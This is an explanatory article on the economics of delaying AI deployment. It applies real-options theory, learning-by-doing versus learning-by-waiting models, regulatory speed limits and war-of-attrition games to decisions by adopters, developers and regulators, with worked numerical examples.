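# The option value of waiting before deploying new AI capabilities

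## What is the option value of waiting, and how is it calculated?

The option value of waiting is the gain from keeping a decision open until more information arrives, instead of deciding now. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, first for governments considering building on wild land and then for firms considering building factories. Waiting has this value only when the outcome is uncertain, the choice is hard to undo, and the decision-maker may learn something in the meantime. The OECD gives the same conditions in its account of cost-benefit analysis.

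Decisions about artificial intelligence often meet all of these conditions. An adopter is an organisation or professional that deploys AI built by someone else, such as a hospital or insurer. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, builds the most capable models and decides when to release them to others. Either may discover too late that a system fails in a way that nobody caught in testing. An adopter that waited could have learned about the failure from others' experience, but it would have gone without the system's benefits in the meantime.

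A cost is sunk when the spender cannot get it back. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a steel plant, which is of no use for anything but steel and so loses its resale value just when its owner would want to sell. Office computers are partly sunk too, because they resell for well below their purchase price, and so is the money a firm spends on hiring and training. For an organisation adopting AI, Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, counts integration, migration, controls and the redesign of work processes as sunk. (Tewari works for a venture firm that invests in AI.)

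A decision is irreversible to the extent that undoing it after bad news arrives is impossible or causes losses. An adopter can usually switch a system off, but it can't recover the money it spent on integration and may lose some customers. A developer that sells access to a model over the internet can withdraw that access, but one that publishes open weights, the model's parameters for anyone to download, cannot recall them.

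The working-paper version of *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) uses the example of a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park, but if the government waits, it can still build next year. A simple comparison of costs and benefits misses this asymmetry. The correct rule is to build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some positive margin.

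An organisation that waits can learn in several ways. Some information emerges with time and laboratory study of a model, whether or not anyone deploys it, which is learning by waiting. The organisation can also pay for its own trials, usually a small pilot. And it can watch other people's deployments, which reveal faults that appear only in real use. Those who deploy are learning by doing, and an organisation that watches them gives up only the time it spends waiting.

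### A worked example

Suppose an insurer could deploy an AI system to handle claims. Deployment costs a sunk 100, in whatever unit one likes. The insurer puts the probability that the system is safe at 0.7, and a safe system is worth 200. With probability 0.3 the system has a hidden failure mode and causes a loss of 60, on top of the 100 already spent. Deploying now is therefore worth

0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 60 − 100 = 140 − 18 − 100 = 22.

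Business schools teach the net present value rule, which is to go ahead with a project whenever its expected benefits, in today's money, exceed its cost. Under that rule, the insurer would deploy.

Now let it wait a year. The revelation probability, q, is the chance that a hidden failure mode comes to light, in time to act on it, while the insurer waits. If the system is safe (probability 0.7), no failure surfaces, and the insurer deploys and gains 200 − 100 = 100. If the system is unsafe and the failure surfaces (probability 0.3q), the insurer drops the project and neither gains nor loses. If the system is unsafe and the failure stays hidden (probability 0.3 × (1 − q)), the insurer deploys and loses 160. The expected result is

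0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × (1 − q) × 160 = 70 − 48(1 − q) = 22 + 48q.

These payoffs come a year later, so they have to be discounted, or converted into today's money. At a discount rate of 10%, 110 next year is worth 100 now, and waiting is worth (22 + 48q)/1.1. If a failure is certain to come out (q = 1), waiting is worth 63.6. The option value of waiting is then 63.6 − 22 = 41.6, nearly twice what the project is worth if the insurer deploys at once. If nothing can come out (q = 0), waiting is worth 20, and the insurer loses 2 by delaying. The break-even is at a q of about 0.05, so on these figures even a small chance of learning about a failure would justify waiting a year.

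Delay is rarely that cheap. Suppose the year also costs the insurer 20 in lost profit, measured in today's money. Waiting then pays only if

(22 + 48q)/1.1 − 20 > 22,

which means 22 + 48q > 46.2, or q > 24.2/48, or about 0.50.

| Revelation probability q | Deploy now | Wait a year | Wait a year, with 20 of lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 22 | 30.9 | 10.9 |
| 0.50 | 22 | 41.8 | 21.8 |
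| 0.75 | 22 | 52.7 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 22 | 63.6 | 43.6 |

The insurer now has to judge whether hidden failures of this kind are more likely than not to surface within a year. This is harder than the arithmetic, and the answer depends on who else uses the system and whether they report what goes wrong.

The example assumes that the insurer deploys the system after a year without bad news, but such a year is strong evidence of safety only if q is high. With q at 0.5, it raises the probability that the system is safe from 0.70 to about 0.82. The example also leaves out false alarms. If a safe system had a 10% chance of looking unsafe after a year, and the insurer then dropped it, the break-even q would rise from 0.50 to 0.65.

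The result depends most on the assumption of irreversibility. Suppose the insurer could deploy now and, if a failure surfaced during the year, stop and recover half of the 160 it stood to lose. Deploying now would then be worth 22 + 24q/1.1, and with lost profit of 20, waiting would not be worthwhile even at q = 1. If the insurer could recover all 160, waiting would be worth less than deploying even with no lost profit. McDonald and Siegel make the general point that waiting has no value when an investor can always get the money back.

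### A hurdle for values that keep moving

The insurer is waiting for one fact, but many investors face a value that keeps rising and falling. Pindyck leads into that case with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will change to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300, while waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $386. The $86 difference is the value of being able to wait. Pindyck recommends counting the option as a cost of building. The full cost is then $1,186, made up of the $800 for the factory and the $386 option the firm gives up, which is more than the $1,100 the factory is worth.

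McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved the problem for a value that changes continuously, and Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, made the approach standard. V is the value of the project and I is its sunk cost. V follows a random walk in percentage terms, with yearly standard deviation (volatility) σ. The interest rate is r. The payout rate, δ, is the share of the project's value that an investor forgoes each year by holding only the option to invest. This share may represent profits the project would have earned or value lost to rivals who enter the market.

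The right to invest, F, is worth something even when V is below the cost, because V may rise. In Pindyck's derivation F takes the form aVᵇ, where a is a constant and

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( ((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ² ).

Let V* be the value at which the investor should stop waiting. At that point the option must be worth exactly what investing yields, so aV*ᵇ = V* − I. The two curves must also have the same slope there, or the investor could do better by moving a little earlier or later, so abV*ᵇ⁻¹ = 1. Multiplying the slope condition by V* and substituting gives b(V* − I) = V*, and hence

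V*/I = b/(b − 1).

The investor should act when value over cost reaches this hurdle. Under the net present value rule the hurdle is always 1.

Pindyck's baseline sets both r and δ at 4%, so the terms in r − δ vanish, leaving b = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²). At 20% volatility, 2r/σ² is 0.08/0.04 = 2, so b is ½ + 1.5 = 2 and the hurdle is 2.0, meaning the project has to be worth twice its cost. At 40% volatility, b falls to 1.37 and the hurdle rises to about 3.7. Pindyck regards volatility of 20 or 30% as conservative for many projects.

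| Payout rate δ (interest rate 4%) | Hurdle at 20% volatility | Hurdle at 40% volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 8% | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Most of the disagreement about whether to wait for AI is over whether the top or bottom row of the table applies. A payout rate of 30% means the opportunity is disappearing fast, and at 40% volatility it lowers the hurdle from 3.7 to 1.3. The familiar advice to wait until benefits are double the costs is right for slow-moving opportunities but badly wrong for short-lived ones. The insurer's system is worth 122 before its cost of 100, a ratio of 1.22. On a loose comparison, it would clear only one of the six hurdles in the table.

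A project's value may also drop to zero without warning. McDonald and Siegel account for this risk and mention high-technology firms whose product becomes useless when another innovator brings out something better or cheaper. In their model, the risk works like a higher discount rate. A 10% yearly chance of sudden worthlessness lowers the hurdle from 2.0 to about 1.5.

The option to invest in a project can be valuable even when investing today would yield no profit. In one of McDonald and Siegel's cases, with volatility of about 14% and a discount rate of 2%, the option to invest in a project that would only break even today is worth 25 cents per dollar of project cost. If the project's value is expected to shrink by 5% a year, the option is worth about 6 cents per dollar.

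Some evidence suggests that real investors behave this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compared the theory with the capacity decisions of Canadian copper mines. The option model explained the size and timing of investments well, and the data rejected the net present value rule. Copper suits the model, however, because it trades on open markets where its price movements are public. Pindyck warns that a new product unrelated to existing ones may have no such market counterpart, in which case there is no theoretical basis for choosing the correct discount rate. New AI capabilities look much more like that product than like copper. Tewari applies the same hurdle to organisations adopting AI, but uses illustrative numbers rather than estimates. For AI, the formula is better for showing the direction of a factor's effect than for calculating a figure to act on.

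### Why bad news matters and good news mostly does not

The option value of waiting comes only from the chance of learning bad news before committing. Bernanke (1980) showed this in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, while trying to explain why business investment booms in some years and collapses in others. Under his rule, an investor should commit now only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the next period will reveal the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of that mistake.

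The insurer's numbers fit the rule exactly. The chance that the coming year exposes a mistake is 0.3q, and the mistake costs 160, so the expected saving from waiting is 48q. Delay costs 24.2 in next year's money, which is 2.2 of interest on a project worth 22 plus 22 for the lost profit of 20 with interest. Waiting is worthwhile when 48q is greater than 24.2, which gives the same break-even q of about 0.50.

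The 48q does not depend on the value of a safe system, 200. Maoz (2004) explains why in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. An investor who commits today and one who waits for good news both collect the profits that follow the good news. Their results differ only in what happens before then, so the size of the eventual success cancels out. Bernanke named this the bad news principle in the 1983 published version of his article: for a given current return, the willingness to invest now depends only on how severe the possible bad news is. Maoz concludes that a regulation that trims only very high profits makes a project less valuable but need not change when a firm should enter.

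In the insurer's case the principle needs a small qualification, because waiting delays the whole payoff by a year. Raising the loss from an unsafe system from 60 to 100 lowers the break-even q from 0.50 to 0.38. Raising the value of a safe system by 40 instead increases the break-even q from 0.50 to 0.56, because waiting then forgoes more interest. A more valuable safe system is therefore a modest reason to deploy sooner.

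Bernanke also points out that uncertainty is a reason to wait only if it is likely to shrink soon. If nobody will know more in a year than today, q is zero, and being very unsure is no reason to delay.

### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists had reached a similar result by a different method. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it. Analysts at the time commonly replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages and made the whole decision at once. This ignored the chance to learn first, which biased the analysis towards development. The correction, called quasi-option value, is the value of preserving when one expects to learn minus the value of preserving when one does not. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option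 Value* (1985) describes it as a shadow tax on development, just large enough to lead an analyst who ignores learning to the right decision.

For the insurer, waiting with certain news is worth 63.6 and waiting with no news is worth 20, so the quasi-option value is 43.6. The option value of waiting was 41.6. The two differ by 2 because quasi-option value is measured against waiting without news, while the option value of waiting is measured against deploying now. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two concepts were formally equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, showed that they are not. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait, so it can be positive even when waiting is a bad idea. When q is 0.3, the insurer's quasi-option value is 13.1, but delay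 costs 22 in interest and lost profit, so it should deploy now. This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher's account, in which irreversibility lowers the benefits of going ahead and one then weighs those benefits against the costs as usual.

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land, an assumption that matters a good deal for AI. Critics replied that some information comes only from development, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed that this strengthens the case for some development. An oil company, for example, learns whether an offshore structure holds commercial quantities of oil by drilling exploratory wells, but a biologist can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone felling the forest. Fisher and Hanemann thought the forest case was more common in environmental policy. They also pointed out that how much development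 is justified depends on how much is needed to learn something. If one exploratory well is enough, the company should drill only one. Whether AI is more like the oil case or the forest case is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between failure modes.

### When the option language misleads

An organisation can easily say it is "keeping its options open" when it is simply undecided. A financial option is a contract with a price, an expiry date and an enforceable right, and an organisation that puts off a decision about AI may have none of these.

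A firm may not be able to wait. Pindyck mentions a patent about to expire, and a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. In such cases the choice is now or never, so the net present value rule is correct. Rivals can also end the option by moving first, at a date the firm cannot predict.

An organisation may also have no real intention of walking away from a project. *What Is Not a Real Option*, a business strategy paper by Adner and Levinthal (2004), is mainly concerned with this problem. It argues that splitting a large commitment into small payments does not create flexibility. Flexibility comes from stopping the payments when results are bad, which organisations find hard to do, partly because nobody can prove that a project has failed. A technology that missed its target might have hit it with another year and a larger budget, and one that customers rejected in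 one market might be accepted in another. The managers who run a project will make these arguments to the executives who review it, and without an expiry date they can keep making them indefinitely.

Adner and Levinthal think that option reasoning suits "wait and see" situations, where outside events resolve the uncertainty, better than "act and see" situations, where the firm's own efforts produce the news and keep revealing new things to try. A firm can preserve its willingness to stop by fixing the target, market and deadline in advance, but it will then sometimes drop a project that had unexpectedly led to something valuable. When critics treated this as a problem of implementation, Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied in *Real options and real tradeoffs* that the critics had ignored that loss. *Deepening the real options debate*, a recent article in the *Strategic Management Journal*,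 argues that real options theory can accommodate learning, organisational constraints and behavioural biases, and that management scholars gave up on it too readily.

An adopter that watches other people's deployments is doing something close to "wait and see", so the objection about self-made news applies less, but the one about walking away still applies fully. Suppose the insurer believes that q is 0.8 and waits, at a cost of 20 in lost profit. A failure then surfaces at another company. By then the insurer has announced the project and hired a team, and someone points out that the other company had configured the system differently. If the insurer would go ahead anyway half of the time, its effective q is 0.4, which is below the break-even, and it should have deployed at the start. If it would always go ahead, the year's wait has cost it 22 with no benefit.

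## Can failures be found without deploying the system?

An insurer that waits to adopt AI can watch other insurers, but a whole society that waits has nobody else to watch. It can learn only from laboratory study and the passage of time, so failures that appear only in use stay hidden while it waits. Fisher and Hanemann's contrast between drilling for oil and studying a standing forest therefore matters even more for a society than for a single firm.

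Economists who model the pace of AI adoption have made opposite assumptions about this. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes learning by waiting and concludes that society should adopt gradually. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes learning by doing and concludes that society should often adopt sooner than it would if it could learn nothing.

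### When knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman describe an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose quality grows faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. A disaster does damage in every sector that uses the technology, and some of those sectors then can't switch back. Their example is secondary schools, which might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less. The damage is proportional to the technology's quality, because a more capable system does more harm when people misuse it.

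In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. In their numerical example, that probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40. It falls at the same speed whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

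A sector should switch when

extra output this year > (yearly chance of disaster) × (chance of being stuck) × (present value of the losses that follow).

The sectors with the least to lose should adopt the new technology first. Others follow as the chance of disaster shrinks and the technology's advantage over the old one grows, so adoption typically starts slowly and speeds up later.

Their most surprising result is that when the potential damage is large, faster growth in the technology should usually make adoption slower. One reason is that the damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4%, a yearly loss that starts at 1 and grows by 2.6% a year forever has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71. If the loss grows by 3.8% a year, its present value is 500. A sector stuck with a harmful system therefore loses about seven times as much when growth is faster.

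The other reason is that a short delay gives up a smaller share of the total benefit when growth is faster, because more of the benefit comes in the distant future, which the delay doesn't affect. Giving up the first year loses about 1.4% of a benefit worth 71 in total, but 0.2% of one worth 500.

With these growth rates, full adoption takes about 40 years in the slow case and almost 60 in the fast one. The example assumes that a disaster does damage worth one to five times a sector's output and leaves half of the sectors using the technology unable to switch back. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, adoption of the faster technology starts sooner, in about year 9 instead of year 18, because it pulls ahead of the old technology more quickly, but it then spreads more slowly.

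These figures depend heavily on how productive the new technology is at the start. In the model, it begins no better than the old one, so society gives up almost nothing by waiting in the early years. If it began 50% more productive, about 12% of sectors would adopt it immediately under the same formula. When the damage is smaller than the output the new technology yields, the result about growth also reverses, and faster growth speeds up adoption. But if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay, even when the average damage is small.

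Private firms in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax specific to each sector would correct this. If that is impractical, the government can help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

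### When knowledge comes from use

Gans keeps the hidden harm but changes how people discover it. The model has two periods. If everybody uses AI for one period, society gains a benefit b, but if AI is harmful, society also suffers damage d, which is larger than b. AI is harmful with probability μ. The discount factor for second-period payoffs is δ (which was the payout rate in the previous section).

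The share of society that adopts in the first period is x. The revelation probability, q, is the probability that society finds out by the end of that period that AI is harmful, if it is. It equals x, so q is 0.3 if 30% adopt and zero if nobody adopts. The illustrative values are b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9.

A society that could learn nothing would adopt whenever b exceeds μd, which here means whenever μ is below 0.33.

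Now let society learn, and suppose that it can reverse adoption at no cost. Full adoption yields b − μd in the first period and settles the question. In the second period society keeps AI if it is safe, which has probability 1 − μ, and otherwise drops it. The total is

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

which is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb) = 1.9/3.9, or about 0.49.

So a society that puts the probability of harm at 0.4 should adopt fully. It expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but what it learns is worth 0.54 because it will continue only if AI proves safe.

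If adoption is irreversible, the early adopters are stuck when harm comes to light. Society can still expand to full adoption in the second period if no harm appears. The second period then has three possible outcomes. AI is safe, and society gains b. AI is harmful and nobody has noticed, so everyone adopts and society loses d − b. Or AI is harmful and society has found out, in which case only the share x goes on losing d − b. Adding up both periods gives

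x(b − μd) + δ[(1 − μ)b − μ(1 − x)(d − b) − μx²(d − b)],

which simplifies to

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x).

The last term is the value of learning. It is zero when nobody adopts, because nothing comes to light, and zero again when everybody adopts, because by then there is nobody left to save. The best share balances this term against the ordinary gain or loss from early use:

x = ½ + (b − μd)/(2δμ(d − b)).

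At μ = 0.3 this is 0.5 + 0.1/1.08, or about 59%. The formula reaches 100% when μ falls to b/(d + δ(d − b)) = 1/4.8, or about 0.21, and below that everyone should adopt at once. Once μ passes about 0.375, the whole plan is no longer worthwhile and society should never adopt. Adoption is still about 41% just below that cutoff and drops to zero above it.

| Probability of harm μ | Best first-period adoption, no learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
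|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 100% | 46% |
| 0.40 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The January 2024 manuscript has different versions of some of these formulas, which do not follow from its own objective. Its reversible cutoff has d − δb in the denominator, which would give 0.90 here, even though full adoption at μ = 0.6 would lose 0.44 on average. Its formula for partial adoption gives 77% instead of 59% at μ = 0.3. Its upper cutoff for irreversible adoption is 0.42, the point up to which society would still want to expand after a quiet first period. This cutoff does not account for whether the plan as a whole is better than never adopting.

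These corrections do not change the direction of the results. In the version published the following year under the same title, Gans (2025) again concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, and that the case is stronger when adoption is reversible.

Gans summarizes the cases by comparing first-period adoption with what society would choose if it could learn nothing. An optimist here is someone who would adopt without learning (μ below b/d), and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

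| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Adopt faster | Optimists delay, pessimists adopt faster |
| Learning in the laboratory | No change | Optimists delay, pessimists do not change |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice belongs in the bottom-right cell of the table. Laboratory learning makes no difference when adoption is reversible, because early use then doesn't affect what people learn or what they can do later.

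We can use the same numbers to calculate how good laboratory tests would have to be to justify waiting. Let λ be the probability that tests alone expose a harmful system during the first period. At μ = 0.3, waiting entirely and then following the test results is worth 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.6λ). If adoption is irreversible, 59% adoption is worth 0.28, so waiting is better once tests catch more than about 35% of harmful systems. If adoption is reversible, adopting at once is worth 0.73, while waiting is worth only 0.63 even with perfect tests. A more worried society should care more about tests. At μ = 0.4, waiting is better than a reversible trial if tests catch more than about 72% of harmful systems.

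### How many users does it take?

Gans takes a pessimistic view of pilots by assuming that the chance of detecting harm is proportional to adoption, so a trial on 1% of the population has a 1% chance of exposing a harmful system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies beta testing, in which a developer gives a system to a limited group of users before deciding on a full release. It assumes that each additional user adds less to the chance of learning something. If a test with κ users is certain to teach the developer something, a test with a smaller number of users, n, does so with probability (n/κ)^α, where α is less than 1.

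A test's chance of success depends heavily on α. With 1% of κ, it is 10% if α is 0.5 and 63% if α is 0.1. Suppose κ is the whole population and α is 0.1. In Gans's irreversible case with μ = 0.3, a 1% pilot followed by full adoption if no failure turns up would be worth about 0.43, well above the 0.28 from deploying AI across 59% of society.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first either permits release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After the test, it either approves the system or orders its withdrawal. They cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a beta test of this kind.

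They prefer this rule to taxes and liability because developers and regulators disagree about the risks. A developer that thinks harm is unlikely expects to pay little in damages, so liability hardly slows it down. A tax charged in advance could correct for the developer's optimism only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. Developers would have a reason to pretend to be more pessimistic than they are, to lower their tax.

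Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, concludes instead that liability after the event often works better than restrictions imposed beforehand. The disagreement depends largely on whether the people who build a system judge its risks about as well as the regulator does. Guerreiro and colleagues have also changed their advice since an earlier abstract of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, in which they called regulatory approval or mandatory testing insufficient and favoured testing combined with liability. It would be unwise to treat either ranking as settled.

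Their model represents irreversibility rather crudely, by giving the second period no weight, so there is no later decision that matters for a test to inform. The regulator then allows systems whose expected benefits exceed their expected harm and forbids the rest. In Gans's version, a partial trial is still worthwhile when early users can't go back, because it can protect everyone who has not yet adopted the system.

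### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models both kinds of learning together. A firm increases the scale of a technology over time, through development or deployment. People learn both from the increase in scale and from the passage of time. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener to go ahead, because it either bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain. The regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how keen it is.

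The recommended policy is an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out the path it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and caps the firm's path there. The firm is free to choose anything below the cap and pays no tax. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Applied loosely to Gans's irreversible case with μ = 0.3, the cap would be 59% in the first period and 100% in the second if no harm had appeared.

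Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best worst-case guarantee. Whatever the firm knows and however keen it is, society can count on a certain expected payoff, and no other policy guarantees more. The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and in that case no policy can beat the regulator running the technology itself. The expected payoff from doing that is therefore the most any policy could guarantee.

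The speed limit also never does worse than the regulator's own path. A firm that always goes up to the cap follows that path exactly. A firm that stays below the cap must either have learned something bad or want to keep the option of stopping in case bad news arrives. Because the firm is keener than society to deploy, anything that makes the firm hesitate would make society hesitate at least as much, so society gains from the firm's restraint.

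This reasoning would fail for a firm that held back a good system for its own reasons, such as protecting an older product, but the model excludes such firms.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would always still want to follow later. A regulator that cannot bind its successors can therefore use it. The theorems do not determine how high the limit should be, which depends on the regulator's beliefs and on how society weighs gains against harm.

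The model's case for going slowly depends heavily on the assumption that the scale can never go down. Because every increase is permanent, going slowly preserves a choice that would otherwise disappear. If a firm could cut back immediately and without loss, restraint would preserve nothing, and Gans's reversible case suggests that the regulator should often want a large early trial. A cap designed for open weights could be much too strict for an AI model that its developer can withdraw.

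Slowness can also give people time to develop safeguards and laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for this by letting a harmful technology become safe at some rate, which may be lower when the technology is already at large scale. A speed limit is still the best policy in this case, though the regulator's preferred path changes.

In June 2026, they also judged that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments seemed premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. This evidence comes from learning by doing, and it covers only the kinds of harm that would have become visible within three years.

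### Which harms show up in tests?

All of these models assume how learning happens and don't measure it, so answering the question requires looking at particular harms. Some harms can be found without any users. For example, red-teaming, in which experts try to make a system misbehave, can establish before release whether a model will help write malware. It is less useful for predicting how many people will want that help or what they will manage to do with it.

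Gans expects laboratory tests to work when the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory. Drugs, medical treatments and building materials fit this description reasonably well, and the rules for testing these products already cover AI inside them.

A pilot can reveal everyday errors well but is likely to miss rare disasters. If a failure affects one user in 100, it has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in a pilot with 300 users. If it affects one user in 10,000, that chance falls to 3%, and reaching 95% would take about 30,000 users. Even then, somebody has to notice the failure and report it.

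Other harms arise from how people respond to a system once many of them have it. Gans argues that laboratory study can pick up only the direct effects of a system, so it may miss these harms. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change behaviour after a full launch. Tests can also make a system look worse than it is. Gans points out that AI makes student work harder to assess, which could demotivate students at first, though over a longer period it could offer them personal tuition. A short trial might pick up only the loss of motivation and delay a useful system.

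Neither a short, wide deployment nor waiting is likely to reveal a slow harm. *The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) models workers who become more productive by using AI but may build expertise more slowly. Some end up with few skills and depend on AI entirely. This is a theoretical model with fitted numbers, so it can't establish that the trap exists. If it does, a firm that deployed AI widely would see output rise in the first year and might take this as good news. Adding users would not help much, because the harm emerges only after people have used the system for a long time. Waiting without using the system would reveal nothing either. The natural way to look for such a harm is to follow a small group of users for several years, which none of the two-period models can represent.

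Older technologies give some idea of what happens when a product is widely used before its failures are found. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans recalls that Thomas Midgley invented both freon for refrigerators, which damaged the ozone layer, and anti-knock petrol, which spread lead pollution. Governments eventually reversed the decisions to use these products by forcing a change to alternatives that cost more at the time, but people could not undo the damage already done.

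Other switches were harder. People knew for many decades that petrol cars polluted more than electric ones, but large numbers began switching only recently. Light-water nuclear reactors became dominant after they were chosen for submarines, and rival designs fell behind, even though heavy-water reactors were probably safer.

These cases suggest that reversibility shouldn't be treated as fixed. Wide use makes harm easier to see, but it also gives people time to build their work around the technology. Policy scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, regulators know too little to act well, and by the time they know enough, change has become difficult. A bank could drop an AI system easily in its first month, but only with great difficulty in its fifth year. If the harm takes five years to appear, Gans's irreversible column applies, even though adoption looked reversible at the start.

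This favours small trials over both a general delay and a general launch, at least where people can learn from them. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments so that people can identify harms while they can still be limited. Acemoglu and Lensman name experiments in a few sectors as an important topic for future work, so they are closer to Gans on this point than their models imply.

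### Does the regulator gain by waiting too?

Option reasoning also applies to AI laws, and Rinehart (2025) uses it in *The Value of Waiting* to argue against passing them early. A regulator that waits to use its authority can see where problems arise and write a better rule, while one that hurries may get the rule wrong. Rinehart adds that the United States already has consumer protection law, powers to recall products and more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI. Rinehart acknowledges that companies face legal uncertainty while the regulator waits.

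Laws can be irreversible too, but the option to regulate later is valuable only if regulation can still be effective then. Suppose, using Gans's numbers again, that the probability of harm is 0.3 and everyone adopts AI unless the regulator intervenes. If adoption is reversible, the regulator can allow it and order a withdrawal if harm appears. This approach is worth 0.73, the best result available. If adoption is irreversible, the same approach is worth only 0.19, because everyone is already stuck with AI by the time the regulator learns of any harm. Limiting first-period adoption to 59% would be worth 0.28.

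Even when adoption is reversible, this patience is worthwhile only while the probability of harm is below about 0.49. Rinehart also holds that for existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival, detection is more important than prevention. That could be right for a danger that gives clear warning and leaves time to respond, but otherwise detection comes too late to help.

Gans also recommends that a regulator unsure whether to restrict AI try to keep adoption reversible. It might, for example, require a bank to maintain a working alternative to its AI system. The alternative costs money every year and looks wasteful if nothing goes wrong, but without it the regulator may have no practical way to act on what it learns.

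## When does it pay to let someone else deploy first?

The insurer in the worked example could learn from other insurers only if some of them deployed while it waited, and they may be waiting for it to go first. Each deployment creates an information externality, which lets other firms free-ride by learning from it without sharing the cost. The decision is therefore a game, in which how long a firm should wait depends on what it expects the others to do.

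### Two firms, each hoping the other will go first

Suppose two firms can each deploy the same AI system. After all costs, a safe system is worth 10 to each of them, and an unsafe one costs the first user 20. The chance that the system is unsafe is 20%. The firm that goes first expects

L = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.

The other firm watches, follows at once if the system is safe, and stays out if it isn't. It expects

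F = 0.8 × 10 = 8.

Both firms would rather deploy second, but neither earns anything until someone deploys first. This is a war of attrition, a game in which every player delays because each gains if another moves first.

If the firms behave alike, they can't both plan to deploy on the same known date, because each would do better by holding off a moment longer to see what happened to the other. Their timing has to be unpredictable. Let h be each firm's hazard rate, the chance per year that it deploys, given that nobody has deployed yet. Waiting a short time dt costs a firm the interest on the 4 it could have had, which is rL × dt at a discount rate of r. With probability h × dt the rival moves in that time, and the firm gets 8 instead of 4. The firm is willing to do either only if the two balance:

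h(F − L) = rL, so h = 0.1 × 4/(8 − 4) = 0.1 a year.

Bulow (2004) gives the same kind of condition for two rivals fighting over a prize. If the hazard rate were any higher, both firms would strictly prefer to wait, and if it were lower, both would deploy immediately. If each firm deploys at a rate of 0.1 a year, their combined rate is 0.2, so the first deployment takes five years on average.

Each firm is always willing to deploy today for 4, so the whole game must be worth exactly 4 to it. The first deployment produces 4 + 8 = 12 for the two firms together, but the random delay before it multiplies that by 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds, which leaves 8, so 4 for each firm. A planner in charge of both firms would have one deploy immediately and collect the full 12. The delay therefore wastes 4, which is everything the second firm could have gained by learning from the first.

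With N firms, each firm is indifferent between deploying and waiting only if the other N − 1 together deploy at a rate of 0.1 per year, so each deploys at a rate of 0.1/(N − 1). The average wait until the first deployment is therefore 10(N − 1)/N years.

| Number of firms | Average wait for the first deployment | Total value when firms wait for one another | Total value if a planner sends one at once |
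|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 years | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 6.7 years | 12 | 20 |
| 10 | 9.0 years | 40 | 76 |
| 100 | 9.9 years | 400 | 796 |

The expected wait for the first deployment approaches ten years as the number of firms grows. The combined rate at which a firm's rivals deploy stays at 0.1 a year, regardless of how many firms there are. Each firm's own rate therefore shrinks as firms are added, and the total rate falls from 0.2 a year towards 0.1.

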